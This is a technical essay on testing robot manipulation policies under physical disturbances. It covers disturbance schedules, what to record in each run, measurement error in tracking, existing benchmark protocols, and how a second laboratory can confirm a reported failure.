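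The range of the draws matters more than these details, because of the distribution overfitting in the CALVIN audit. One precaution is to withhold some types of disturbance until the test. *ENVS* (2026), a study of software agents that operate a computer screen, reserves 24 generators of interruptions for evaluation and gives every model the same schedule of interruptions. A robot benchmark could likewise publish slides and jolts in advance but keep another disturbance, such as a rotating plate, secret. Developers would then have to prepare for disturbances they had not seen, although other laboratories could check the secret cases only after their release.

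The organiser could publish the program, wait for developers to submit final versions of their policies, and then take the seed from a source that nobody controls, such as a lottery result. This would stop developers from tuning their policies to the perturbations drawn, and the organiser from trying many seeds and choosing one that suits a favoured policy.

A laboratory could still run the schedule several times and report only its best result. Gläßer and colleagues consider a central service necessary to prevent this. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) describes one for physical benchmarks. A server registers a trial as soon as a team starts the software, and each team has a limited number of trials in a given period. In the grasping task, the server sends the object layout only after registration, and an operator places the objects to match an outline laid over the camera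 image. The same server could also specify a disturbance.

The tester should see each case only after the robot has started moving. A tester who knew beforehand that the cup would slide right could set it down slightly to the left, or wait with a hand on the correct side. The instruction still has to come early enough for the tester to prepare, perhaps two seconds before the earliest possible trigger, and a sound should mark the trigger. The policy should receive neither the instruction nor the sound.

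Once the organiser publishes the seed, its cases are no longer secret. A policy that arrives a year later can face the same cases, but its developers may have trained on them. It can face new cases instead, but this gives up the benefit of sharing cases with earlier policies. In the example above, new cases would raise the requirement from 7 per policy to 19. Running the older policy again on the new cases would restore the pairing, if someone still has the robot and the policy in working order.

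### When a hand carries out the schedule

If a motorised slide moves the cup, each disturbance will be close to the one the program drew. If a person moves it, the seed still fixes the assigned disturbance, but the one the person produces varies. This variation affects the terms of the formula in different ways.

Averaging over more cases still works if the errors are independent from run to run. The main loss is that two policies assigned the same case no longer face the same physical event, which reduces the benefit of sharing cases. For example, the policy discussed earlier succeeds in 90 percent of runs when the cup moves early and 30 percent when it moves late. The schedule assigns half of the cases to each moment, and each case runs once. A slide always moves the cup at the assigned moment, while a person moves it at the wrong moment in a quarter of runs.

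| | Slide | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Success in cases assigned early | 90 percent | 75 percent |
| Success in cases assigned late | 30 percent | 45 percent |
| σ² | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.2175 |
| Cases per policy, none shared | 75 | 75 |
| Cases per policy, all shared | 47 | 68 |

The last two rows apply the formula to a gap of 20 points, using these variances for both policies. The person's errors make early and late cases less distinct, which lowers σ² and raises B by the same amount. Sharing cases reduces the runs needed per policy by 28 with the slide but by only 7 with the hand. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, gives a similar figure of 57 matched pairs for the same gap and notes that the number depends on how often the two policies disagree.

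Some of B comes from the policy and would remain even with a perfect machine. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports that, across four sets of cases, three simulated runs of one policy from the same seed gave inconsistent outcomes on 39 to 60 percent of seeds. The simulator was deterministic, so the differences came from randomness in how the policy chose its actions. With that randomness also fixed, each of 100 cases had the same outcome in all three repeats. On a physical robot, slightly different images would soon lead the policy to different actions even with its randomness fixed.

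The assumption most likely to fail is that both laboratories draw from the same distribution. If one tester usually moves the cup 8 cm when the schedule calls for 10, that laboratory runs an easier test, and running more cases won't correct it. Suppose each laboratory has one tester, whose habits shift every policy's success rate by an amount that varies between testers with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between the two laboratories then has a standard deviation of about 7 points from this source alone. With z = 2.49, the laboratories could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 18 points, however many cases they ran. With four testers in each laboratory, the limit falls to about 9 points. If every tester runs both policies, the shift largely cancels, which is also why RoboArena could compare policies fairly across unmatched sites.

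Conditions can also drift from one session to the next. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study with an inexpensive physical arm, one policy succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, then in 2 of 10 when retested six days later. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, so drift is possible but not certain. The formula treats all runs as independent, so it ignores drift. Running the two policies back to back reduces the effect of drift on the comparison, and repeating a few earlier cases at the start of each session would help show whether conditions had changed.

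## What must be recorded so that others can check a perturbation test?

A seed lets a second laboratory rebuild the scheduled disturbance, but it doesn't show how far the cup actually went, whether the tester was late, or how many runs an operator stopped early. To check the result, others need a record of what was planned and what happened in each run.

### A record for the cup moved 10 cm

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a plate, and the tester's script is to slide the cup 10 cm while the robot reaches for it. The invented record below describes one run. Positions are in centimetres on the table, with x pointing away from the robot and y to the robot's left.

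| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Saved version 3, with the file's fingerprint; predicts 10 steps and carries out 8, at 10 steps per second |
| Random state | Seed 1,000,012, set at the start of the run |
| Starting scene | Photograph; cup at (40.2, −5.1), handle pointing at the robot; plate at (55.0, 20.0); blinds closed |
| Rule | When the gripper first comes within 6 cm of the cup, slide the cup 10 cm to the robot's left without turning it |
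| Assigned perturbation | Move of (0, +10.0), no rotation |
| Realised moment | Gripper within 6 cm at 3.4 seconds; cup moving from 3.6 to 4.1 seconds; four old commands in the queue when it started |
| Realised displacement | Move of (−1.1, +9.0), which is 9.1 cm, 7 degrees towards the robot; cup turned by 12 degrees |
| Measurement | Fixed depth camera, with the cup still and uncovered before and after; error about 0.5 cm per position |
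| Delivered by | Tester B, by hand along a taped line, without knowing which policy was running |
| Run status | Run 12 of 40, completed; the operator stopped run 11 before the trigger, for a camera fault |
| Success criterion | Cup upright on the plate and gripper open within 60 seconds of the start |
| Outcome and judge | Failure; the gripper hit the rim at 5.2 seconds and tipped the cup. Judge C scored the video without knowing the policy |

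When the cup actually moved affects how a reader should interpret this failure. The policy takes in an image every 0.8 seconds, and it took one at 4.0 seconds, while the tester's hand was still moving the cup. If the cup moved at a steady speed, it had covered about 7.3 of its 9.1 cm by then, so for the next 0.8 seconds the arm headed for a place almost 2 cm short of where the cup stopped. A reader told only "we moved the cup 10 cm" might think the policy had ignored the move.

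### Why each field matters

A policy's name is not enough to identify it, since π0.5 was trained differently for each of RoboColosseum's two tracks. How the policy is run also matters. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is a physical benchmark whose tasks include picking cans off a rotating turntable. It reports that π0.5 takes 0.22 seconds to compute its next movements, while DreamZero, which runs on two processors instead of one, takes 1.63 seconds. At the benchmark's medium speed of 15 degrees per second, a can 15 cm from the centre travels 0.9 cm in the shorter time and 6.4 cm in the longer. On this task, π0.5 earned 71.3 of 100 progress points and DreamZero earned 15.2. Wang and colleagues think the delay probably contributed to this gap but was not the only cause.

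The random state is worth recording because one policy can do very different things from the same situation. In simulation, Zhang, Liu and colleagues sometimes restarted GR00T N1.7 twice from an identical state, and the two runs ended with the tool 11 to 41 cm apart. Fixing the random seed can't prevent such differences on a physical robot, so the record should also contain the commands the policy issued.

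Recording the assigned and realised perturbations in separate fields takes little work. In *ProWorld* (2026), a program creates missed grasps in simulation by replaying successful runs with the arm shifted off its path. A file links each replay to the original run and lists the requested shift and the shift achieved when the gripper closed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a rule of "at least 0.5 m" for moved bottles. Such a rule sets only a minimum, so only the realised field gives the actual distance.

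The record needs to include a code name for the person who delivered the disturbance, so that readers can compare testers. It also needs to include the tool the tester used and whether the tester knew which policy was running.

The record should include stopped runs and the reason for each stop. In the xArm6 test, leaving out the collisions and emergency stops would have raised the success rate of the policy without CoRe from 21 percent to 27 percent. That change is small compared with the gap to CoRe's 90 percent, but it could reverse the order of two similar policies. In simulated tests of changed instructions, Zhang, Liu and colleagues discard a case if the scene can't be built, if the change never happens, or if the robot has already met the new goal. They state these rules and skip the same seeds for every method, so a reader can repeat the selection.

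When a perturbed run ends early, the record must state whether the tester or the robot caused it. In UMI-Bench, a run ends early if the scene clearly leaves the range in which the task makes sense. If a cup rolls off the table and no cause is recorded, readers can't tell whether the tester pushed it too hard, which spoils the test, or the robot knocked it off, which is a failure.

The success criterion also has to cover what happens after the disturbance. UMI-Bench scores the final stable state, and an object loses its placement points if a later action knocks it over. This rule is fair when only the robot acts, but the robot would also lose points if a tester pulled a cup off a plate after the robot had placed it there. The protocol should state whether the robot must put the cup back, and how soon.

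Kress-Gazit and colleagues propose a way to write such conditions exactly. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about measurements over time, and software can check its formulas against a log. For the cup, a formula might be

□(moved → ◇[0,20] on plate).

The square means "at all times" and the diamond means "at some time in the interval". The formula requires that whenever the cup has been moved, it is on the plate at some point in the following 20 seconds. The software can also compute a margin, which shows how close the run came to meeting or breaking the condition. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that supplying the measurements is the hard part on a physical robot. Here the software would need the time when the cup moved.

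### Measuring the disturbance

The camera, the robot's controller and any force sensor often run on separate clocks. The cup in the example moved at about 18 cm per second, so a 0.05-second offset between the camera and controller clocks shifts its recorded position by almost 1 cm relative to the gripper. A simple way to check the offset is to have the controller switch on a lamp in the camera's view at a logged time. The sampling rate also limits precision. UMI-Bench logs the robot's state 30 times a second, and the cup would travel 0.6 cm between entries.

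For the cup's position, a laboratory can use a depth camera and a program, such as the well-known FoundationPose, that matches the image to a three-dimensional model of the object. FoundationPose works well when the object is in clear view, but in a perturbation test a hand usually blocks part of it. *You Only Touch Once* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the program's estimates with those of a motion-capture system for four objects. The average position error was 5.5 mm in clear view and 82.9 mm when an operator's hand covered more than half of the object, which is too large an error for measuring a 10 cm move. The program sometimes tracked the hand instead of the object.

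Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *VICON*, found a similar pattern in 47,222 images of people handling five objects. FoundationPose's median error was 4.0 mm when the object was visible and 21.8 mm when a hand covered much of it. Its estimate was off by more than 20 mm or 15 degrees in 51 percent of images. Many of those failures came after the hand had moved away. The estimate was still wrong in 39 percent of the images with a clear view, almost always because the program had lost track of the object earlier and never recovered. A tester who relies on continuous tracking could therefore record a wrong final position even when the cup is fully visible. Detecting the cup again once the hand has gone avoids this.

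Jeon and colleagues fill the gap with a sensor glove that tracks the hand. While at least three of its eight pressure sensors touch the object, the software treats the object as moving rigidly with the hand. The median error falls to 0.9 mm when the object is in view and 3.9 mm when it is under the hand, and tracking fails in only 2.5 percent of images. The method suits a tester who grips and carries the cup, but it would help much less with a nudge from one finger or the back of the hand. All the recorded sessions involved slow movements.

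Reflective markers and infrared cameras are more accurate. *Optimisation and Comparison of Markerless and Marker-Based Motion Capture Methods* (2025) reports errors below a millimetre but describes the systems as expensive, bulky and dependent on a controlled room. Markers also change the cup's appearance, so a laboratory should leave them on in every run, including the undisturbed ones.

Tracking the tester's hand instead of the cup is less accurate. *WinDEX* (2026), a system that reconstructs hand movements from video, had an average wrist error of 9.6 mm against motion capture. The tracker behind *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a collection of recordings from body-worn cameras, had an average error of 9.2 mm over the joints of the hand. Both works also report smaller errors, of 6.1 and 4.5 mm, calculated after shifting, rotating and scaling the estimated hand to fit the true one. These measure how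 well the system captures the hand's shape, so someone measuring how far a hand pushed a cup needs the larger figures. The cup may also slip, so the hand's path only approximates the cup's.

A rigid tool with its own tracker should be easier to follow than a bare hand. *Robot-Driven Calibration and Accuracy Assessment of Meta Quest 3 Inside-Out Tracking* compared a consumer headset's tracking with the known motion of a robot arm and found an error of 0.6 mm. People's movements are harder to track than a robot arm's. *XR Reality Check* (2025) tested headsets under different movements and surroundings and found a short-range error of 1.4 cm for the HoloLens 2, about 2.8 times that of the Apple Vision Pro. A laboratory should measure its own tracker's error at the speeds at which its testers move.

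Disturbances made by a machine are easier to measure, because its sensors give its position. Ye and colleagues measured how accurately a second robot can track an object it carries. Two arms with touch sensors gripped an object, worked out its position from the contact, and carried it about 10 cm along a random path. With no further sensing, the average position error along the path was between 2.2 and 6.5 mm, depending on the object.

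Testers need a separate sensor to measure force. The tool Bayón and colleagues used for pushing people has one between the pusher's hand and the other person's body. Jeon and colleagues put sensors in a glove and calibrated each one against a digital scale, with average errors between 0.7 and 2.9 newtons. Those errors are acceptable for a firm grip, since the median force per sensor in their recordings was 10.9 newtons, but too large for a gentle slide. Pushing a 300-gram cup across a table with a friction coefficient of 0.4 takes only 0.4 × 0.3 × 9.8 ≈ 1.2 newtons. For a blow, the record should include the momentum before contact.

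### What a 1 cm error does to a 5 cm move

A displacement is the difference between two measured positions, so it contains the errors of both. If the camera places everything 1 cm too far to the left, the errors cancel and the displacement is correct. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ in each direction, the error in the displacement has standard deviation √2 · σ in each direction.

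If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large in every direction, an average error of 9.6 mm in three dimensions corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 mm along each axis. The displacement then has an error of about 8.5 mm along the line of the move and the same across it.

| Measurement | Average error per position | Range containing 95 percent of measurements of a true 5 cm move |
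|---|---|---|
| Hand tracking, as in *WinDEX* | 9.6 mm | 3.3 to 6.7 cm |
| Depth camera in clear view, as tested by Ye and colleagues | 5.5 mm | 4.0 to 6.0 cm |
| Markers, assuming an error of 1 mm | 1 mm | 4.8 to 5.2 cm |

The error perpendicular to the move also affects the measured direction. With hand tracking, it would typically be off by about 10 degrees for a 5 cm move. An untouched cup would appear to have moved 1.1 cm across the table on average.

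These errors can make a consistent policy look erratic. For example, a policy might always recover when the cup moves less than 5 cm and never recover when it moves further. If the cup really moves 4.5 cm each time and the error is 8.5 mm, the recorded move will exceed 5 cm in 28 percent of runs. A reader would see the policy recover after some moves recorded as 5.5 cm and fail after others recorded as 4.5 cm, and might blame the policy's randomness. The reader can check for this only if the record includes the measurement error.

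Measurement error also makes testers look less consistent than they are. If a tester's moves actually vary by 1 cm and the tracking adds 0.85 cm, the recorded moves will vary by √(1 + 0.72) ≈ 1.3 cm. A laboratory can measure the tracking error separately by repeatedly recording a stationary cup, then a cup slid exactly 5 cm along a ruler. The spread in those recordings comes from the tracking.

Errors of this size matter when someone repeats the run. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which evaluates robots in a simulator matched to the real scene, replays the joint movements of physical runs. A small error in an object's starting position can change when the gripper touches it, so a run that succeeded on the robot may fail in the simulator. The method therefore tries up to eight starting positions, shifted by as much as 1 cm along each axis of the table and rotated at random, and stops when one succeeds.

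### Turning an improvised session into parameters

If a tester improvised, a laboratory can still work out much of the realised perturbation from video, even though none was assigned. Someone marks each moment when a hand touches the cup, and the frames just before and after contact. The cup is usually visible and still in those frames, so its displacement and rotation can be measured. The robot's log gives the gripper's position at the same moments. Together, the video and log give a description like "with the gripper 4 cm away, the cup moved 9 cm to the left in half a second". A second person should mark some of the runs independently, because the two may disagree about when contact began.

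The video has to be shot from a place where the perturbation is visible. In UMI-Bench, the policies receive images only from cameras on the robot's wrists, and the benchmark keeps those videos for auditing. Third-person video is optional and used only for debugging. A wrist camera pointing at the plate would miss a tester moving the cup behind it. A fixed camera that covers the whole table would record the move, and the policy needn't receive its images.

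The cup's movement under the hand is much harder to recover. *Hand2Robot* (2026) reconstructs object movements from recorded demonstrations so that robots can learn from them. On 1,000 recordings of people handling objects, standard FoundationPose output had an average error of 6.8 cm. Choosing the most plausible path over the whole recording reduced this to 3.4 cm, which is still about a third of a 10 cm move. If the tester pushed the cup 15 cm and then pulled it back 5 cm, the clear frames before and after would show only a 10 cm move. A policy that saw the cup halfway through the original movement would have faced a different problem from one tested on the reconstruction.

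Video also does not record force directly. *HOForce* (2026) reconstructs the motion and forces of a hand on an object from a single depth-camera video, but such forces are estimates. Two fingers squeezing a cup from opposite sides produce the same motion whether they squeeze with 2 newtons or 20. Similarly, a tester can hold a cup still against the gripper's pull with different amounts of force, and that force determines whether the robot can pull it free. For a sliding cup, the estimate depends on the cup's weight and on friction, so doubling the assumed friction coefficient doubles the estimated force needed to overcome friction in the same video.

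The video doesn't show what the tester intended either. A 6 cm move might be a deliberate small nudge or a failed attempt at 12 cm. The tester may have acted because the robot hesitated, or may have been about to act anyway. If the policy takes no audio input, a few words spoken during the run, such as "it slowed down, so I'm moving the cup", would record some of the tester's reasoning. Asking afterwards is less reliable because the tester then knows whether the robot succeeded.

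A reconstruction also covers only the runs that someone filmed and kept. In the ARSTAG tests, Li and colleagues show the outcome of all 40 scored attempts at grasping the cone, but only selected pictures of the runs in which an operator moved the target. A reader could use those pictures to estimate how far the target moved, but not how many other attempts there were.

The parameters recovered from a session describe particular disturbances. Another laboratory can repeat those disturbances as a script, but the script would not reproduce how the tester chose them.

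### What existing protocols record

The guide by Kress-Gazit and colleagues gives the most detailed advice on reporting physical tests. They ask researchers to state the success criteria, the number of runs under each condition, when the runs were done, the starting scenes, and how those scenes relate to the ones in training. An evaluator can restore a scene by laying a stored photograph over the live camera image and moving the objects until the two match, or by using marks on the table.

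The guide's example report compares two policies that put an energy bar on a wooden tray. An evaluator who had no part in the training ran each policy 20 times from ten starting scenes, without knowing which policy was active. The runs took place on two days, four days apart. Policy A succeeded 13 times and policy B 14 times, which doesn't show that either is better. The failure descriptions are more useful. Six of A's seven failures came from missing or dropping the bar. B picked up the bar every time, and its six failures came from moving away from the tray or putting the bar in the wrong place.

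The guide also recommends a rubric with a yes-or-no question for each step. On a pancake task, one policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs but flipped the pancake in all 23. A tester could add questions about which step the disturbance interrupted and whether the robot completed that step afterwards, which the guide doesn't include. It treats the starting conditions as the most important part of the environment for "non-interactive tasks", and its example report has no place to record interference during a run.

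UMI-Bench tests policies trained with the Universal Manipulation Interface, a hand-held gripper that people use to record demonstrations without a robot. The benchmark has ten tasks with 50 runs each. A photograph and a structured file define every starting scene. The file lists the task, the target region, whether the condition appeared in training, and the objects, with their appearance, material, positions and orientations. Operators place the objects on a transparent board printed with a grid of 5 cm squares.

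The grid is convenient for resetting a scene but too coarse on its own to measure a disturbance. If testers record only that a cup moved from one square to the next, the cup may have travelled anywhere from almost nothing to almost 10 cm along that axis.

For every run, the software saves the policy's commands, the robot's actual motion, timestamps and a summary file with the model, hardware and timing. People score the runs afterwards and save the scores in a separate file, so a second judge can work from the same evidence. Wang and colleagues also provide a checklist for operators, from checking the lighting before a run to checking that the package is complete after it. The only change the protocol makes during a run is to rotate the turntable at 8, 15 or 30 degrees per second. Because the speed is set in advance, the file format doesn't need a field for events during a run, and it has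 no field for recording that a person moved something.

ManipulationNet, the benchmarking service described by Chen and colleagues, addresses the separate risk that a team did not do what it reports. It sends out identical physical objects. For one task, these are steel pegs and a transparent board made to within 0.02 mm, with holes that leave 0.02 to 3 mm of clearance. For cable routing, which needs less precision, teams print the parts themselves from shared files.

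After the central server registers a trial, it sends a random code. The team must show this code to a camera separate from the robot to prove that the recording began after registration. During the run, the server requests frames at random moments, and the team's computer replies with a hash of each frame, a short string calculated from the file that changes if even one byte changes. At the end, the computer sends a hash of the whole video. The team can upload the video later over a slow connection, because an edited video would no longer match the hashes. Committee members then check the code, the hashes, and whether the video agrees with the events the team's software logged at the time.

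These checks show that a video is genuine and that the team hasn't hidden the trial, but not how hard someone pushed a cup. The log records the status of the task, such as finished or skipped, but not disturbances. Adding them would be fairly easy, since the software already receives messages from the robot and the committee already compares logged times with the video. The committee would still need measured displacements to tell a gentle push from a hard one.

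| Protocol | Starting scene | Evidence about the run | Interference during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kress-Gazit and colleagues' guide | Photograph laid over the live image, or marks on the table | Rubric, descriptions of failures, robot signals | No field |
| UMI-Bench | Photograph, structured file and grid | Wrist video, commands, robot motion, timing | Turntable speed, set beforehand |
| ManipulationNet | Standard objects, and a projected layout for some tasks | External video with hashes, log of task status | No field |
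| Zhang, Liu and colleagues' physical test | Matched layout for each pair | Success, collisions and stops, with causes | Each joint's jolt; for moved objects, a count of those out of place |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues come closest to a full perturbation record in their xArm6 test, but they don't report how far the operator moved each object.

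## How can another laboratory confirm a failure that a tester found?

While improvising, a tester slides a cup away just as the gripper closes. The fingers shut on nothing, and the arm carries on to the plate with an empty gripper. The tester reports that the policy fails when the cup moves late. With a good record of the run, a second laboratory can check this claim in several ways:

| What the second laboratory does | What it establishes if the failure appears | What stays open |
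|---|---|---|
| Watches the video and reads the log | The failure happened once | How often it happens, and why |
| Repeats the recorded disturbance on the same robot | The failure can happen again | Whether it depends on that robot or room |
| Repeats it on another robot of the same type | The first laboratory's equipment is not the cause | Whether it depends on the exact disturbance |
| Rebuilds the scene in simulation | The failure also occurs where software can change one factor at a time | Whether the simulator produced it |
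| Tests a family of similar disturbances | How wide the weakness is | What happens outside the family |

One genuine video of a failure is enough to refute a claim that the policy always recovers, but it doesn't show how often the policy fails. A second judge can also use the video to score the run independently.

To repeat the disturbance, the laboratory can run the policy live or replay the commands that the policy issued the first time. If the policy runs live, the arm may be in a slightly different place when the cup moves, but a second failure is evidence about the policy. If the laboratory replays the commands, the arm does not respond to the camera images, so the laboratory learns whether those movements lead to an empty gripper but not whether the policy would choose them again.

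Another laboratory can repeat the disturbance through the robot's own motors, as with the replayed joint displacements on the xArm6, or by moving the cup with a slider.

The first step on a second robot is to run the policy undisturbed. If it succeeds in 18 of 20 such runs in the first laboratory and 11 of 20 in the second, failures there after someone moves a cup may have little to do with the move. RoboArena's seven universities, which use the same Franka setup, would be well suited to run this check.

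### Exact replay is hard even in simulation

Software should be able to repeat a simulated run perfectly. Pakdamansavoji tested this in CALVIN-MAX with a control that replays an undisturbed run up to a chosen step, goes through the procedure for making a change without changing anything, and then lets the policy continue. Each of the ten policies had to pass this check before its evaluation, with 8 to 40 runs per policy.

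Of the 293 control runs, 283 matched the original bit for bit, and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction. The ten that did not match exactly diverged after a collision check that the software performs whenever it makes a change. When Pakdamansavoji repeated those ten without the check, all matched exactly.

The control worked this well only because the software replays every run from the beginning in a fresh process. Loading a saved state from the middle of a run let objects drift by up to 1 cm, because CALVIN's observations leave out information that the simulator holds, such as velocities and the controller's target pose. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in PhysX, a widely used physics engine, where runs restored from a saved state diverge by millimetres to centimetres once objects touch. They too replay from the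 start, using the scene's seed and the recorded motor commands.

A physical laboratory can run the same control by repeating undisturbed runs from the same starting scene and counting how often the outcome changes. If a policy succeeds 90 percent of the time and chance alone decides which runs fail, the outcomes will differ in 18 percent of pairs of runs, far more than the 1 percent of control runs that changed an outcome in CALVIN-MAX. A second laboratory needs to know how often outcomes change by chance before drawing any conclusion from one repeated failure.

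### A perfect replay can repeat a false failure

In one simulated run that Zhou and colleagues examined, a policy called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. Within one physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flies out, and the benchmark records a failure. An exact replay would launch the can every time, but the jump is too brief for the camera to catch, so someone watching the recording would see the can in flight without seeing the cause.

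The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX, which made it report an overlap of about 2 cm between objects that were not touching. The engine then pushed them apart in a single step. Zhou and colleagues fed recorded positions to PhysX outside the simulator, and it reported all 20 of the false contacts that they traced. With the smaller threshold of a later version, it reported none. To test whether the false contacts had decided the outcome, they replayed the affected runs, changing only how fast the engine may separate overlapping objects. They made the change 0.1 seconds before the can flew out, so everything earlier stayed identical. LingBot-VA had failed 23 of 90 runs on this task. The simulator had thrown an object in 21 of those failures, and 18 of the 21 became successes under the changed setting.

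But changing one factor can have side effects. When Zhou and colleagues kept the new setting on throughout new runs, LingBot-VA's success rate on another basket task fell from 87.5 to 50 percent. A limited change just before the failure therefore gives better evidence of the cause than a permanent change.

Scoring software can produce false failures too. In an early version of CALVIN-MAX, pushing the arm while it carried a block appeared to lower one policy's success rate by 63 points because the software was comparing the block with an outdated reference position. After Pakdamansavoji corrected this, the drop was 1 point. Rerunning the early version would have reproduced the 63-point drop, so a second laboratory should check the scoring rule separately from the run.

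### Starting from the moment after a failure

A laboratory can also skip the disturbance and place the robot directly in the situation that followed it. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulation. Six kinds of policy ran on 130 tasks without disturbance, and a vision-language model identified from the videos when each failing run first went wrong. The benchmark contains 2,178 states recorded in this way.

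Before each test, the software restores the recorded state and shifts every loose object by a random distance of up to 2 cm in each horizontal direction. It starts five runs with the gripper open and five with it fully closed. A fixed random seed gives every policy the same shifts, and each run lasts at most 520 steps.

Liu and colleagues sort the states by what the robot must do to recover. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six policies tested. Each rate is an average over four groups of tasks, weighted equally.

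| What recovery requires | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the same action again | The gripper missed a bowl that has not moved | 15 to 48 percent |
| Adapting the action | The object has moved or turned slightly | 15 to 26 percent |
| Restoring the object first | The failed grasp displaced the bowl so far that the robot must reposition it | 10 to 16 percent |
| Clearing something else first | Another object now blocks the task | 0 to 5 percent |

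GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 86.5 percent of ordinary runs on these groups of tasks and 17.8 percent of runs that started from recorded failures. All six policies did worse as recovery became more demanding. Comparisons between individual policies need more caution, because Liu and colleagues report identical rates for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT in 7 of 16 results, which is unlikely for separate sets of runs.

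The 2 cm shifts help confirm a failure because a policy that fails from ten slightly different positions has trouble with that kind of situation, while a failure from one exact position might not recur if the cup moved by a millimetre. A physical laboratory could do the same by laying the cup where the video shows it after the failure, then varying its position within 2 cm.

But this method doesn't confirm the original report about the late-moving cup. The test begins after the cup has moved, so it can't show whether, or how often, the late move causes a missed grasp. Half of the runs also start with the gripper closed, whether or not it was closed in the original run. And because the states come from failed runs, the low success rates measure how hard it is to recover from a failure, not how often failures happen.

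The policy's settings also matter. Policies recovered less often as they carried out more actions between images, from 4 up to 32. A second laboratory that ran the same policy with fewer actions between images might see it recover and wrongly conclude that the first laboratory had made a mistake.

### Rebuilding a real failure in simulation

A simulated copy of a physical run would let the second laboratory repeat the run without the robot. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, measured how often such a copy ends the same way as the physical run. The robot had to pack a plush toy in a small box, thread a rope through a clip, or push a T-shaped block to a target. The researchers scanned the robot's workspace with a phone and used videos of a person handling the toy and the rope to estimate how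 each one bends. They then replayed the commands from physical runs in the simulator, starting each object in its original position.

| Task | Real failures that failed again | Real successes that succeeded again |
|---|---|---|
| Toy packing | 132 of 169 (78 percent) | 106 of 131 (81 percent) |
| Rope routing | 77 of 105 (73 percent) | 276 of 300 (92 percent) |
| T-block pushing | 111 of 112 (99 percent) | 63 of 80 (79 percent) |
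| Total | 320 of 386 (83 percent) | 445 of 511 (87 percent) |

A failed replay is good evidence of a real failure, since replays failed about six times as often after a real failure as after a real success. But 66 real failures became successes in replay, including more than a quarter of those in rope routing, so a successful replay is weak evidence against a failure on that task. Zhang, Sha and colleagues suspect that simplified contact or friction makes the toy too easy to handle in their simulator. With the T-block, the simulator made the task too hard.

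Nobody disturbed the robot in these runs. With a disturbance, the simulator would also have to reproduce another object's movement accurately, and a tester's hand often hides that movement from the camera.

The agreement also comes from replayed commands, which test only the simulated physics. When Zhang, Sha and colleagues let the policies run live in the simulator, the policies' success rates there correlated with their physical ones at 0.90 to 0.94, depending on the task. With a standard simulator, the correlation for rope routing was 0.24. Even when success rates correlate highly, the same individual runs may not fail in both settings. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that a physical run and a simulated run from the same starting scene may agree poorly. To compensate, it averages simulated results from 20 starting positions within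 a 2 cm square around the real one.

To confirm a failure, a laboratory should fix the number of attempts beforehand and report how many failed. The search in *R2S-Eval* stops at the first success in up to eight attempts, which is reasonable for reproducing a run that succeeded but would be badly biased for a run that failed. If each simulated attempt has an 83 percent chance of failing, eight independent attempts would include at least one success 77 percent of the time. The laboratory would then usually conclude that it could not reproduce a failure that in fact recurs in most attempts.

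Building the simulated copy is often the harder part. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Real2Sim*, automated it for 500 physical runs drawn at random from DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. Three AI models judged whether each simulated run matched the real one in object, action and final position. The system produced 242 matching copies, 28 partial matches and 230 failures. This result is generous, because each judge could choose the best of up to five candidates and one favourable judge was enough. Common problems were missing or merged objects, wrong starting positions, and grippers that nudged an object without lifting it. Clutter, poor light and hidden objects made these problems more likely, and a person reaching into the scene will at least hide some objects.

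Some newer simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings how a scene changes, instead of calculating the physics. They tend to overestimate how well a policy performs, so they are especially unreliable for refuting a failure. *DreamFAR* (2026) compared such a simulator with a real robot on three tasks, with 32 runs of each policy on each task in both settings. Average progress in the two settings had a correlation of 0.71 and was usually higher in the simulator. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier learned simulators often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Its training method cut the average error in predicted success rates, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

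A learned simulator can predict too few failures if its training recordings contain none. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined learned simulators of a four-legged robot whose training data contained no falls. Policies trained in them fell in all 80 runs in a physics simulator, but the learned simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of 512 runs. Likewise, a simulator trained only on clean grasps may be unable to show a cup slipping.

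A rebuilt scene is most useful for finding the cause of a failure that a physical test has already repeated. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) records a robot's commands 30 times a second and can replay them in a matching simulated scene. It also restarts a task from the same conditions and changes one factor at a time, such as the lighting, the object or the robot's starting pose. Physical trials remain its final measure of performance. For the late-moving cup, the laboratory could vary the cup's distance, then its direction, and test the most harmful combination on the physical robot.

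### Failures that happen only sometimes

Many failures don't happen every time. If a policy fails with probability p under a given disturbance, the chance that n independent repeats show no failure is

P(no failure) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate is 30 percent, a laboratory that repeats the test five times has a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of seeing no failure, and it might then call the report mistaken. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the laboratory needs n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) repeats, where p is the true failure rate.

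| True failure rate | Chance that five repeats show no failure | Repeats for a 95 percent chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 5 |
| 30 percent | 17 percent | 9 |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 77 percent | 59 |

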